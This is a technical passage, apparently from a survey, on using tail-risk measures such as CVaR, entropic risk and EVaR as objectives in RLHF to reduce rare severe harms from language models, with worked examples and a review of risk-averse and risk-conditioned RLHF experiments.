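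Law invariance simplifies the choice of measure. Föllmer and Weber describe a theorem by Shigeo Kusuoka that every law-invariant coherent measure is the highest of some set of weighted averages of CVaRs at different alphas. If the measure is also comonotonically additive, it is a single weighted average, called a spectral measure. Föllmer and Weber's broader definition of a spectral measure also allows some weight on the worst possible cost.

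### The zero point of a cost model

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change how well the scores fit the annotators' comparisons. A cost model trained only on comparisons therefore has an arbitrary zero.

Translation invariance prevents the arbitrary choice of where to put zero on the cost scale from changing which policy looks safer. Average squared cost lacks this property. If one policy always has a cost of 3 and another has a cost of 0 or 5 with equal probability, their average squared costs are 9 and 12.5, so the first looks safer. After adding 10 to every cost, the averages become 169 and 162.5, and the second looks safer. With CVaR or entropic risk, both policies' risks would rise by exactly 10, so their order would not change, but a cap on the risk would still have to rise by 10 as well.

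Annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so their choices don't fix the zero point of the cost scale, which can differ from prompt to prompt. If a cost model scored all answers to medical questions 5 points too high, those answers, including the good ones, could fill the pooled tail. Translation invariance of the pooled measure doesn't help, because the error differs between prompts.

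The per-prompt tail doesn't have this problem because the error is constant within a single prompt, so it adds the same amount to the objective whichever policy the developer considers. The pooled tail fits rare severe harms better in other respects, but it needs judgments that are comparable across prompts. Safe RLHF's safety labels provide one reference point for such comparisons.

The case for translation invariance is weaker on a scale with a real zero, such as the number of people injured. A developer might reasonably become more averse to further injuries when some are already certain, and a risk measure that averages the squared number of injuries would reflect that.

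### The unit of a cost model

The unit of a comparison-based scale depends on how consistently annotators agree. If more careful annotators made the same judgments with fewer mistakes, the gaps between scores would widen even though the harms had not changed.

Positive homogeneity keeps the ranking of policies the same when the unit changes. If every cost doubles, so does every policy's CVaR, and the developer only has to double the cap. Entropic risk lacks this property. With θ = 1, a policy that always has a cost of 1 has an entropic risk of 1, and a policy that has a cost of 3 in 20% of responses and 0 otherwise has an entropic risk of 1.57. Dividing all costs by 10 changes the risks to 0.1 and 0.068, which reverses the ranking. Multiplying θ by 10 would restore it. A value of θ that works for one cost model therefore can't be reused for another without comparing their scales.

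Föllmer and Weber think positive homogeneity is questionable even in finance, because it lets an acceptable position stay acceptable at any size. A very large position may be impossible to sell without moving the market, or may bankrupt its owner. A similar problem arises for language models when the stakes differ. Suppose a chatbot and an agent that controls a power grid have the same pattern of failures, but each of the agent's failures is 1000 times as harmful. Positive homogeneity makes the agent's risk exactly 1000 times as high, even if the developer would want to be disproportionately cautious about it. This is a good objection when the unit of harm is meaningful, but with an arbitrary unit, a disproportionate penalty on high scores may just reflect how the cost model was scaled.

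Positive homogeneity also protects only against a uniform change of unit. A cost model could compress the gaps between the worst harms, which is likely with Safe RLHF because its training loss flattens. Suppose that the worst hundredth of one policy's responses all have a cost of 6, while those of another policy are split evenly between 1 and 10. Their CVaRs at alpha = 1% are 6 and 5.5. If the squared scores measured the harm more accurately, the CVaRs would be 36 and 50.5, and the second policy would be riskier. Of the measures in the first table, only VaR always ranks policies the same way when the scale is stretched but the order of the costs stays the same. VaR depends only on that order, so it can't measure how severe the tail is.

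### Adding costs and mixing responses

In finance, Z + W is the result of holding two positions at once, and a gain on one can offset a loss on the other. *Convex and coherent risk measures*, by Föllmer and Schied, explains convexity similarly, with an investor who splits money between two strategies and receives a weighted average of their results. Majumdar and Pavone give a version for robots, in which one robot can make up for another's failure. A language model's answers to different users rarely offset each other this way, because a helpful recipe for one user does not reduce the harm to another who received instructions for self-harm.

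Harms do add up within a single response or conversation, so subadditivity is useful there. If the CVaR for each of 14 categories of harm is at most 1, the CVaR of their total is at most 14, however the harms are related. Separate limits on VaR give no such guarantee, as in the example of the wrong dose and the leaked phone number.

The guarantee applies only if the total harm is the sum of the parts. Two answers might each be harmless and together complete the instructions for a weapon. Rau-Bredow (2019) raises a related objection in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*, that a bank merger can create risks the separate banks did not have. For a language model, the remedy is to score the whole conversation, because scoring answers separately can miss danger that comes from combining them.

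Serving many users is closer to mixing distributions than to adding losses. If a company sends half its users to one policy and half to another, each user bears the loss from one policy's response, not the average of the two policies' losses. *Risk Measures on P(R) and Value At Risk with Probability/Loss function* (2012) points out that such mixing differs from diversifying a portfolio. *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions* (Wang and Wu, 2022) notes that diversification reduces variability, while mixing, like throwing a die to choose between two models, increases it.

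Even under a coherent measure, a mixture of two policies can have a higher risk than either policy alone. Policy B, with its rare cost of 1000, has a CVaR of 10 at alpha = 1%. So does policy F, which has a cost of 10 in every response. If half the users get each policy, the worst 1% of all responses consists of policy B's disasters, now 0.005% of the total, and responses from policy F. The average cost in that 1% is 14.95, so two policies that each meet a cap of 10 exceed it when the company deploys them together. The same can happen with a single model that behaves like policy B on half of the prompts and like policy F on the rest.

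Wang and Wu prove that this tension is general. They consider risk measures that change by a fixed multiple of any constant added to every cost. Of these, only multiples of the mean are convex both when costs are averaged and when distributions are mixed. Entropic risk meets a weaker condition. A mixture of two policies is never riskier than the riskier of the two, because its E[exp(θZ)] is a weighted average of theirs.

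Föllmer and Weber identify the law-invariant measures that meet this weaker requirement, under which a mixture of two acceptable distributions is acceptable and a mixture of two unacceptable ones is not. Under mild conditions, the only coherent measures among these are expectiles. An expectile is the level at which the average excess of losses above it, multiplied by a fixed factor of at least 1, equals the average shortfall below it. A developer who prefers CVaR can still use it, but must calculate it from the pooled responses of all the deployed models, in the proportions users will receive them.

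## Conditional value at risk as a training objective

CVaR is coherent, and unlike VaR it rises when the worst outcomes become more severe. Minimizing it requires only a small change to ordinary reinforcement learning, and several groups have tried training language models this way. Their experiments mostly used an alpha of 10% or more, so they tested the method on common failures rather than rare ones.

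### The average of the worst cases

When costs vary smoothly, CVaR is the average of all costs at or above VaR. This shortcut fails when many responses have the same cost. Policy A has a cost of 10 in 1% of responses and 0 in the rest, so its VaR at alpha = 1% is 0. Averaging all costs of at least 0 gives the mean, 0.1. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), which uses CVaR to limit costs in reinforcement learning, also gives a formula that avoids this problem:

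CVaR(Z) = (1/alpha) · ∫ q(u) du, for u from 1 − alpha to 1

Here q(u) is the quantile of the cost Z at level u. For policy A, q(u) is 10 throughout the top 1% of levels, so its CVaR at alpha = 1% is 10.

### The threshold form

During training, the policy keeps changing, and so does the set of responses that belong to the tail. In 2000, R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula that handles this by adding a threshold, η:

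CVaR(Z) = min over η of { η + (1/alpha) · E[max(Z − η, 0)] }

The excess, max(Z − η, 0), is the amount by which a cost Z exceeds the threshold η. Raising η slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by P(Z > η)/alpha times that amount, because only costs above the threshold lose excess. The total therefore falls as long as more than a fraction alpha of the costs exceed η, and rises once fewer do. The minimum is at VaR, as *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) also states. At that point the second term is the average excess in the tail, so adding η gives the average cost in the tail.

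For policy A at alpha = 0.5%, the expression equals 20 − η when η is between 0 and 10, and η when η is above 10. Its minimum is 10, at η = 10.

For any fixed η, the expression is an ordinary average, so a developer can estimate it from a random batch of responses. Apart from sampling error, a poorly chosen η always makes a policy look riskier than it is.

The threshold form also leads to the definition that Ni and Lai use, in which each case has a weight w between 0 and 1/alpha and the weights average 1. For any such weights and any η,

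E[wZ] = η + E[w(Z − η)] ≤ η + (1/alpha) · E[max(Z − η, 0)]

Therefore, no reweighted average can exceed CVaR. The two sides are equal when η is VaR and all the weight is on the worst alpha fraction of cases.

### Why only tail responses affect the gradient

To reduce CVaR, a developer needs its gradient, written ∇, which shows how CVaR changes with each of the policy's parameters. For any score f(Y) that doesn't itself depend on the policy,

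∇E[f(Y)] = E[f(Y) · ∇log π(Y | X)]

This follows from writing the average as a sum of π(y | x) · f(y) and using the fact that ∇π = π · ∇log π. The term ∇log π(Y | X) is the direction that makes the response Y more likely. Applying this to the threshold form gives

∇CVaR = (1/alpha) · E[max(c(X, Y) − η, 0) · ∇log π(Y | X)]

with η at VaR. VaR also moves as the policy changes, but this adds no extra term, because small changes in η have almost no effect at the minimum. *RiskPO* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason, credits the CVaR policy gradient to Tamar and colleagues (2015).

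A response at or below the threshold has no excess, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. Training makes responses above the threshold less likely, in proportion to their excess. If η is 5 and alpha is 1%, a response with a cost of 4 gets a weight of 0, one with a cost of 6 gets 100, and one with a cost of 15 gets 1000. The probability removed from responses above the threshold goes to other responses, but the CVaR term doesn't favor a helpful answer over an empty one, so the reward and the KL penalty have to do that.

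With a separate cost model and a cap on CVaR, the developer can replace the usual training score, r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y), with

r(x, y) − (λ/alpha) · max(c(x, y) − η, 0)

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. This makes it much harder for good responses to offset bad ones. The earlier policy with 9,999 responses at −1 and one at 1000 met a cap of 0 on its mean cost, but its CVaR at alpha = 1% is about 9. Rewording harmless responses so that they score −2 has no effect on CVaR until about 99% of all responses score −2.

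### Frequent moderate harm and rare extreme harm

The three policies from the first section all have a mean cost of 0.1. CVaR can distinguish them only if alpha is small enough.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 10 in 1% of responses | 1000 in 0.01% | 0.1 in all |
| CVaR at alpha = 1% | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| CVaR at alpha = 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| CVaR at alpha = 0.01% | 10 | 1000 | 0.1 |

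CVaR ranks policy C as the safest at every level shown. At alpha = 1%, however, policies A and B tie because CVaR takes a plain average inside the tail. All of the harm from both policies falls in the worst 1% of responses, so each policy's CVaR is its mean harm divided by alpha.

The gradient has the same limitation. Policy B's VaR at alpha = 1% is 0, so each response's excess over the VaR is its whole cost, and the CVaR gradient is exactly 100 times the gradient of the mean. Training policy B on CVaR at this level would initially be equivalent to training it on expected cost with a multiplier 100 times as high.

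A smaller alpha breaks the tie between policies A and B but creates another one further into the tail. At alpha = 0.1%, policy B ties with a policy that has a cost of 100 in 0.1% of responses.

### Risk-averse RLHF

Chaudhary and colleagues call their method risk-averse RLHF (RA-RLHF). They tested it mainly on GPT-2, a small language model with 117 million parameters. In one task, the model continued movie reviews from the IMDB website and earned a higher reward for more positive text. In the other two, it continued Wikipedia comments (the Jigsaw dataset) or web text (RealToxicityPrompts) and earned a higher reward for less toxic text. The method works as follows:

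1. Fine-tune the model on positive or non-toxic text, and keep a copy as the reference policy.
2. In each round, sample 128 prompts, generate one response to each, and score the responses.
3. For the first 30 rounds, train on all 128 responses.
4. After that, discard a steadily growing share of the highest-reward responses. When 95% of the rounds are over, only the worst fraction alpha remains.
5. In every round, update the policy on the remaining responses with PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

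The gradual schedule comes from CeSoR, an earlier method for risk-averse reinforcement learning. Chaudhary and colleagues use it so that the policy learns from successful responses before it concentrates on failures.

For a fixed η, the threshold form of CVaR is linear in the policy's probabilities. CVaR is the minimum of many such functions, which is why the earlier mixture of policies B and F had a higher CVaR than either policy alone. Training that starts from such a mixture can end up at either policy and miss a better third one. The mean is linear and doesn't cause this problem, which makes a gradual start useful. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) treats CVaR training as one case of a wider class of non-linear objectives and gives a general algorithm for them.

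Because of the schedule, RA-RLHF trains at its target alpha only briefly. On IMDB, where alpha is 40%, training lasts 194 rounds, but the method reaches its target of 52 responses only in the last 10 rounds. On average over the run, it trains on about 73% of the responses. On Jigsaw, where alpha is 20%, the average is about 62%.

RA-RLHF also departs from the exact CVaR gradient, which would make every response in the tail less likely. The PPO implementation that Chaudhary and colleagues describe rescales the training signals from the remaining responses to average zero, so the better responses among the worst ones tend to become more likely. This can teach the policy to do less badly on difficult prompts, but it weakens the pressure to avoid the tail altogether.

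The next table gives the average reward of responses to the worst prompts, where higher is better. The figures in parentheses are standard deviations over three training runs.

| Task | RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | −1.16 (0.37) | −0.44 (0.51) |
| Jigsaw | 1.69 (0.03) | 2.06 (0.06) |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 (0.08) | 2.83 (0.05) |

RA-RLHF did better on all three tasks. The gains on the two toxicity tasks were several times larger than the variation between runs, but the IMDB result is less certain. Chaudhary and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to a fixed sample of ordinary text. On IMDB it rose from 44.3 to 47.4, a modest loss of fluency. The variety of words stayed about the same, and the policy didn't just repeat a positive word such as "great".

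For these figures, Chaudhary and colleagues picked out the worst prompts by scoring the prompts themselves, then averaged the rewards of the responses. The results show that RA-RLHF handles hostile prompts better on average, but a few of the responses could still be terrible.

RA-RLHF also raised the average reward over all prompts, from 4.29 to 4.58 in a single run on RealToxicityPrompts. This is surprising because ordinary RLHF optimizes the average. One possible reason is that toxic prompts were more common in the test set than in training. Another is that RA-RLHF moved the policy further from the reference. Both methods adjust β to keep the KL divergence near a target, but RA-RLHF measures the divergence only on the responses it keeps. A comparison at equal divergence over all responses would show how much of the gain comes from risk aversion.

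The researchers also ran the IMDB task once on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The average reward on the worst prompts rose from −1.51 to −1.11, and perplexity rose from 22.1 to 23.0. Because of memory limits, they used batches of eight responses and a fine-tuned GPT-2 as the reference policy, and they reached a time limit after training on 70% of the data. The result is encouraging but too limited to establish that the method scales.

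The main weakness of this evidence is that alpha is too large. On IMDB, Chaudhary and colleagues also compared alphas of 40%, 30% and 20%. As alpha fell, average reward rose from 1.57 to 1.74 to 1.76, and perplexity rose from 46.3 to 47.5 to 48.6. Even the smallest alpha covers the worst fifth of responses, whereas a harmful response that occurs once in 10,000 would appear about four times in the entire Jigsaw training run. The experiments therefore show that extra weight on bad outcomes can reduce common toxicity, but they barely test whether it prevents rare severe harm.

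### Risk-conditioned RLHF

An RA-RLHF policy has a fixed alpha, so a developer who wants a different level of caution has to train another policy. Liu and colleagues instead train a single policy that takes alpha as an input. During training, they choose alpha at random from 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. In each round, the policy generates 32 responses to each of eight prompts.

A small network predicts the threshold η from the prompt and alpha. Training raises the prediction when more than a fraction alpha of the responses have costs above it, and lowers it when fewer do. The prediction therefore moves toward each prompt's VaR, and the policy trains on the excess cost above the prediction.

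Liu and colleagues tried several ways of giving alpha to the policy. Describing it in the prompt worked less well than using it to adjust the model's parameters. In their preferred version, a small network blends five sets of extra parameters in the model's attention layers, in proportions that depend on alpha. This adds about 1% to the 70 million parameters of Pythia-70M, the smallest model they tested.

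They evaluated the policies at values of alpha they had left out of training. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses and averaged the worst ones. The table shows the results, converted to costs so that lower is better, at alpha = 20% on a task based on Safe RLHF.

| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.83 | 2.78 | 2.70 |
| Alpha described in the prompt, no training | −0.98 | −1.03 | −1.10 |
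| RA-RLHF at alpha = 90% | −5.57 | −5.62 | −5.68 |
| RA-RLHF at alpha = 20% | −8.58 | −8.57 | −8.63 |
| Risk-conditioned RLHF | −8.54 | −8.61 | −8.68 |

The single policy did about as well as an RA-RLHF policy trained specifically for alpha = 20%. The input also worked as intended. When Liu and colleagues raised it from 16% to 46% on Pythia-70M, the average cost of the worst fifth of responses rose from −8.55 to −6.12.

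These tests favor risk-conditioned RLHF somewhat, because they measure the per-prompt tail that it optimizes, while RA-RLHF optimizes the pooled tail. The same cost model produced both the training signal and the test scores. As a check, Liu and colleagues had another language model, Gemma 4 31B, compare responses from the Pythia-70M policies. At alpha = 20%, Gemma chose the specially trained RA-RLHF policy 56.4% of the time, so the single risk-conditioned policy may be slightly worse.

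The results for the larger models need independent replication. Liu and colleagues report 20 tail rewards for each model on the Safe RLHF task, using RA-RLHF policies with a fixed alpha. Every one is exactly 0.05 higher for Pythia-2.8B than for Pythia-70M. The differences between these two models are all exactly 0.01 on IMDB and exactly 0.005 on RealToxicityPrompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, 18 of the 20 figures are exactly 0.11 higher than for Pythia-70M. Separate training runs on different models would be very unlikely to produce differences this regular. Without an explanation, these figures are weak evidence that the method works at larger scales.

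The smallest alpha in training was 10%, which covers about three of the 32 responses to each prompt. If the policy gave a harmful response to a prompt 1% of the time, all 32 responses would be harmless in about 72% of cases. Risk-conditioned RLHF lets developers adjust caution conveniently, but like RA-RLHF, it is largely untested on rare harm.

### Other work on tail risk in alignment

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) applies CVaR and entropic risk to a form of training in which policies compete to produce the preferred response. It compares them with methods that optimize the average, on a dataset that labels harmful responses at three levels of severity. Such labels could help show whether a method reduces the most serious harms or only the most common ones. Chittepu and colleagues instead constrain the whole cost distribution relative to a reference policy.

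A CVaR objective can't correct a failure that never appears in the training samples. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this by training a second model to generate low-reward outputs more often. It also points out that adversarial training, which optimizes against an attacker, resembles CVaR with alpha close to zero.

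*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls tail risk while an AI agent is running, without retraining the model. Before each step, the system samples several possible outcomes, estimates a tail-weighted cost, and checks whether that cost fits within a safety budget that earlier risky steps have reduced. With Llama-3-70B, the system cut the success rate of indirect prompt injections from 45.5% to 13.95%. A check like this could complement fine-tuning by catching harmful actions that training has not eliminated.

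### Choosing alpha

Liu and colleagues found no generally accepted way to choose alpha in any field that uses CVaR. Regulators sometimes set it, and researchers often compare several values. Studies of energy systems commonly use values between 1% and 10%.

Their experiments show that the choice of alpha can involve a trade-off. On IMDB with Pythia-70M, they measured the average probability of positive sentiment. Over the worst fifth of responses, it was 0.66 for the RA-RLHF policy trained at alpha = 10% and 0.29 for the one trained at 90%. Over the worst four fifths, it was 0.79 for the 10% policy and 0.89 for the 90% policy. The standard deviations were about 0.25, so these differences are uncertain. On the Safe RLHF task, the policy trained at 10% did better at all four test levels.

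For preventing severe harm, it makes sense to choose alpha together with the cap d. Suppose that harmful responses all have a cost L and the rest have a cost of 0. If L is greater than d, the cap allows harmful responses with a frequency of at most alpha · d/L. A developer who wants a harm of 1000 to occur no more than once in a million responses could use either of these settings:

- With alpha = 1% and a cap of 0.1, a harm of 10 can occur at most once in 10,000 responses.
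- With alpha = 0.01% and a cap of 10, a harm of 10 can occur in every response.

Both alpha settings limit the severe harm equally when it is the only harm, but they differ in how much moderate harm they allow. The larger alpha suits a developer who also wants to prevent moderate harm, while the smaller one concentrates training on the most severe cases.

Training with the smaller alpha is also much harder, because a 0.01% tail contains only one response in 10,000. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that the squared relative error of the tail estimate can grow in proportion to 1/(alpha · N), where N is the number of samples. Lowering alpha from 1% to 0.01% could therefore require up to 100 times as many samples for the same accuracy.

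If users can choose alpha, someone could raise it to make the policy less cautious. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers allow only a tested range of values in high-stakes uses such as medical advice, and log what users choose.

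## Entropic risk as a training objective

At alpha = 1%, CVaR gives policies A and B the same score even though policy B's rare failure is a hundred times as harmful. Entropic risk can distinguish them because the weight it gives an output grows exponentially with the output's harm score. Ronald Howard and James Matheson brought it into sequential decision-making in 1972. It is mathematically convenient, partly because it is closely linked to the KL penalty in RLHF, but the number it produces depends heavily on θ and on the scale of the cost model's harm scores. Researchers have applied it to language models mainly to encourage unusually good answers, and hardly at all to prevent harmful ones.

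### Expected exponential cost

The entropic risk of a cost Z is

ρ(Z) = (1/θ) log E[exp(θZ)], with θ > 0

The exponential gives large costs disproportionate weight, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of cost, so a policy whose responses all have a cost of 5 has an entropic risk of 5, whatever θ is. As *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes, the measure approaches the mean as θ goes to 0 and the worst possible outcome as θ goes to infinity.

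For small θ, exp(θZ) is roughly 1 + θZ + θ²Z²/2, and log(1 + u) is roughly u − u²/2. Substituting these gives

ρ(Z) ≈ E[Z] + (θ/2) · Var(Z)

*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) uses this expansion to relate entropic risk to methods that penalize variance. But unlike mean plus variance, entropic risk never rises when responses become less harmful, because exp(θZ) falls whenever Z falls.

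Entropic risk ranks policies in the same order as the expected exponential cost, E[exp(θZ)], because taking a logarithm and dividing by θ don't change the order of two numbers. If the objective contained nothing else, a developer could replace every cost c with exp(θc) and minimize the average. When the objective also includes a reward and a KL penalty, the logarithm matters because it affects how much reward the policy should give up for a further reduction in risk.

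### The three policies under entropic risk

Policies A, B and C all have a mean cost of 0.1. Their entropic risks are:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 10 in 1% of responses | 1000 in 0.01% | 0.1 in all |
| θ = 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| θ = 0.01 | 0.11 | 116 | 0.10 |
| θ = 0.1 | 0.17 | 908 | 0.10 |

For policy B at θ = 0.01, the expected exponential cost is 0.9999 + 0.0001 · exp(10), or about 3.20. Its logarithm is 1.164, and dividing by 0.01 gives 116.

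Entropic risk ranks policy B as the most dangerous at every θ shown, which matches most people's judgment. However, increasing θ tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, raises policy B's risk almost 700-fold. The risk jumps because a harm L with probability p begins to dominate the expected exponential cost once p · exp(θL) exceeds 1. This threshold is θ = log(1/p)/L, or about 0.009 for policy B. The risk stays fairly close to the mean below the threshold and is close to L well above it. The variance approximation does not capture this jump, giving 0.6 instead of 116 at θ = 0.01.

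For policy A, the corresponding θ is 0.46, so a developer who wants to treat policy B's failure as a disaster and policy A's as a nuisance could choose any θ between about 0.01 and 0.4. But finding that range requires knowing roughly how large and how frequent the disaster is.

Entropic risk also depends on the unit of cost. Because it isn't positively homogeneous, multiplying every cost by ten changes the comparison as much as multiplying θ by ten. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) gives this dependence on scale as a reason to prefer entropic value at risk.

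### The worst case behind entropic risk

In its dual form, entropic risk is the worst expected cost after a KL charge for changing the policy's probabilities:

ρ(Z) = max over Q of { E_Q[Z] − (1/θ) · KL(Q ‖ P) }

Here P is the policy's own distribution. To derive this, let Q* be the distribution that multiplies each response's probability by exp(θc), where c is the response's cost, and then divides by E[exp(θZ)] so that the total is 1. The logarithm of Q*/P is θc − θρ(Z). For any other distribution Q, it follows that

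KL(Q ‖ P) = KL(Q ‖ Q*) + θ · E_Q[Z] − θ · ρ(Z)

Rearranging gives

E_Q[Z] − (1/θ) · KL(Q ‖ P) = ρ(Z) − (1/θ) · KL(Q ‖ Q*)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the left side is at most ρ(Z), and it equals ρ(Z) when Q is Q*. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) states the same duality for finite sums.

At θ = 0.01, the worst-case distribution for policy B raises the share of disastrous responses from 0.01% to 69%. The expected cost becomes 688, the charge is 571, and the difference is 116. For policy A, the share of harmful responses rises only from 1% to 1.1%, because each harmful response has a cost of only 10, and a larger shift would increase the charge by more than it increased the expected cost.

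### How the gradient weights responses

The gradient of E[exp(θc)] is E[exp(θc) · ∇log π(Y | X)], by the same rule that gives the CVaR gradient. Taking the logarithm divides this by E[exp(θc)], so

∇ρ = (1/θ) · E[ exp(θc) / E[exp(θc)] · ∇log π(Y | X) ]

Every response has a positive weight that grows exponentially with its cost. Subtracting 1 from the ratio leaves the gradient unchanged, because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own responses. After this subtraction, the weight is close to c − E[c] when θ is small, as in ordinary training against the average cost.

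At θ = 0.01, the gradient of entropic risk weights policy B's disastrous response about 690 times as heavily as the gradient of the mean does. For policy A's harmful response, the factor is only 1.05. CVaR at alpha = 1% gives a factor of 100 for both.

Training is fragile because the weights have no upper limit. If a batch of 128 responses contains one of policy B's disasters, that response gets more than 99% of the total weight. If a harmless response gets the same score by mistake, almost the whole update teaches the policy to avoid it. CVaR can also magnify scoring errors, but by at most a factor of 1/alpha.

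Entropic risk has a threshold form much like that of CVaR, which *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) writes for costs:

ρ(Z) = min over η of { η + E[exp(θ(Z − η)) − 1] / θ }

The minimum is at η = ρ(Z), so η is the entropic risk itself rather than VaR.

### Heavy tails and clipped costs

Entropic risk is finite only if the probability of large costs falls quickly enough to offset the exponential weight exp(θz) on a cost z. If the chance of a cost above z is proportional to 1/z³, the risk is infinite however small θ is, because exp(θz) eventually grows faster than z³. If the chance is proportional to exp(−λz), the risk is finite only for θ below λ. The risk is infinite at every θ for any distribution that is heavy-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' sense, meaning that its tail falls more slowly than any exponential.

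A language model with a maximum response length has a finite number of possible responses, so its highest score and its entropic risk are also finite. But the entropic risk may depend almost entirely on responses too rare to appear in training, and estimates from ordinary batches would then be too low.

A common remedy for extreme scores is to clip the cost at a maximum M. The entropic risk is then at most M, and no response has more than exp(θM) times the weight of a response with zero cost. But clipping discards differences in severity above M, and accounting for such differences was the reason to use entropic risk. With M = 100 and θ = 0.01, policy B's risk falls from 116 to 0.017, well below policy A's 0.11, so B looks safer even though it is more dangerous.

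Raising θ to 0.1 would again rank policy B as riskier, with a risk of 11.6 against 0.17 for policy A, but harms of 100 and 1000 would still count equally at any θ. A cost model whose scores level off for the worst responses has a similar effect, even without clipping.

### Entropic value at risk

Entropic value at risk (EVaR) removes the need to choose θ. The developer chooses alpha, and a minimization finds θ:

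EVaR(Z) = min over θ > 0 of { (1/θ) log E[exp(θZ)] + (1/θ) log(1/alpha) }

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for rewards. If every cost doubles, the best θ halves and EVaR doubles, so EVaR is positively homogeneous. It is also subadditive, which makes it coherent.

The formula comes from Chernoff's inequality, which bounds the probability of a cost of at least z by E[exp(θZ)] / exp(θz). Setting this bound equal to alpha and solving for z gives the expression in braces. Each θ therefore gives an upper bound on VaR, and EVaR is the lowest of these bounds. *Risk-Sensitive Motion Planning using Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2020) also describes EVaR as an upper bound on CVaR.

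In its dual form, EVaR is the highest expected cost under any distribution Q with KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ log(1/alpha). The reweightings that define CVaR all meet this condition, because none of them makes a response more than 1/alpha times as likely. EVaR also allows reweightings that increase the probability of a very rare response by a much larger factor. At alpha = 1%, policy A's EVaR is 10, the same as its CVaR. Policy B's EVaR is 574, because its disaster can become about 5,700 times as likely.

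EVaR therefore distinguishes policies A and B without depending on the unit of cost. Its drawback is that it falls slowly as a disaster becomes rarer. If policy B's disaster became a hundred times rarer, at one in a million responses, the policy's EVaR would fall only from 574 to 381. To meet a cap of 10, the probability would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰², whereas the same cap on CVaR allows one disaster in 10,000 responses. A cap on EVaR at a small alpha thus nearly bans the harm, and a model that samples from its full distribution can't satisfy such a ban. EVaR is also infinite for heavy-tailed costs, since their entropic risk is infinite at every θ.

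### The entropic form of ordinary RLHF

The RLHF objective has the same structure as the dual form of entropic risk. The same derivation therefore applies to each prompt, with reward in place of cost, β in place of 1/θ and the reference policy π₀ in place of P:

max over π of { E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) } = β log E_π₀[exp(r/β)]

The policy that reaches this maximum multiplies each response's probability under π₀ by exp(r/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. The right side is the entropic formula applied to the rewards of the reference policy. The formula gives high values extra weight, which is risk-seeking here because higher rewards are better. In RLHF the developer shifts probability towards reward, in place of the imagined adversary who shifts it towards harm in the formula for costs.

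*Particle Value Functions* (2017) describes this link for problems in which the policy fully controls what happens next. Generating a response is such a problem, because each new token is added to the text. In *Q♯* (2025), Zhou, Wang and colleagues use the identity to steer a language model without retraining it. They train a separate, often much smaller model to predict the distribution of rewards that the reference policy would earn from each point in a response, then use the predictions to adjust the next-token probabilities.

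RLHF's objective for any given policy is still its average reward minus a KL penalty, so the identity doesn't mean that RLHF favors policies with erratic rewards. The exponential appears only when the best policy's score is written in terms of π₀. The KL penalty also provides no aversion to severe harm, so a developer can keep it but needs a separate term for risk aversion. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) uses two separate coefficients, one that sets the penalty for moving away from a reference policy and one that sets how pessimistic or optimistic to be about the environment.

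The formula for the best policy shows how RLHF would treat rare harm if training were perfect. Suppose β is 0.1 and a dangerous kind of response, with a share of 0.01% under π₀, scores one point below every other response. The best policy makes it exp(10), or about 22,000, times rarer, at roughly one in 220 million. But this strong protection improves the objective by only 0.00009 points over the reference policy, so a policy can be almost optimal and still give the dangerous kind of response once in 10,000 responses.

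If the reward model mistakenly scores the dangerous response one point above the others, the best policy gives that response 69% of the time. The calculation is the same as for the adversary facing policy B at θ = 0.01. With heavy-tailed rewards, E_π₀[exp(r/β)] is infinite for every β, which is another way to see Kwa and colleagues' result that a KL penalty can't limit the effect of such errors.

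### Keeping the exponentials stable

Very large exponentials can exceed the range a computer can store. When fine-tuning on whole responses, this is easy to fix by subtracting the largest θc in the batch from every θc before taking exponentials. The subtraction cancels in the ratio, so the weights don't change. This prevents overflow, but the weight can still concentrate on a single response.

The problem is harder when training uses a critic, a second network that predicts the risk of everything that follows from the current state. Developers might want one for long conversations, where risk builds up over many turns. The usual entropic method trains the critic on the squared difference between the exponentials of its prediction and its target. With θ = 1, raising the predicted risk from 0 to 10 multiplies this loss by about 485 million for the same small error. When the predicted risk is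 very low, the loss almost vanishes.

Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss*, recommend a loss from earlier work on hedging. Converted to costs, with v as the prediction and z as the target, it is

(1/θ²) · E[exp(θ(z − v)) − θ(z − v) − 1]

The slope of the expected loss with respect to v is zero when E[exp(θ(z − v))] = 1, which means that v equals the entropic risk of z. The expected loss matches the threshold form up to a positive factor and a term that doesn't involve v. The loss depends only on the gap z − v between target and prediction, so adding a constant to both has no effect. For small gaps it is half the squared error, but a large positive gap can still produce a huge exponential.

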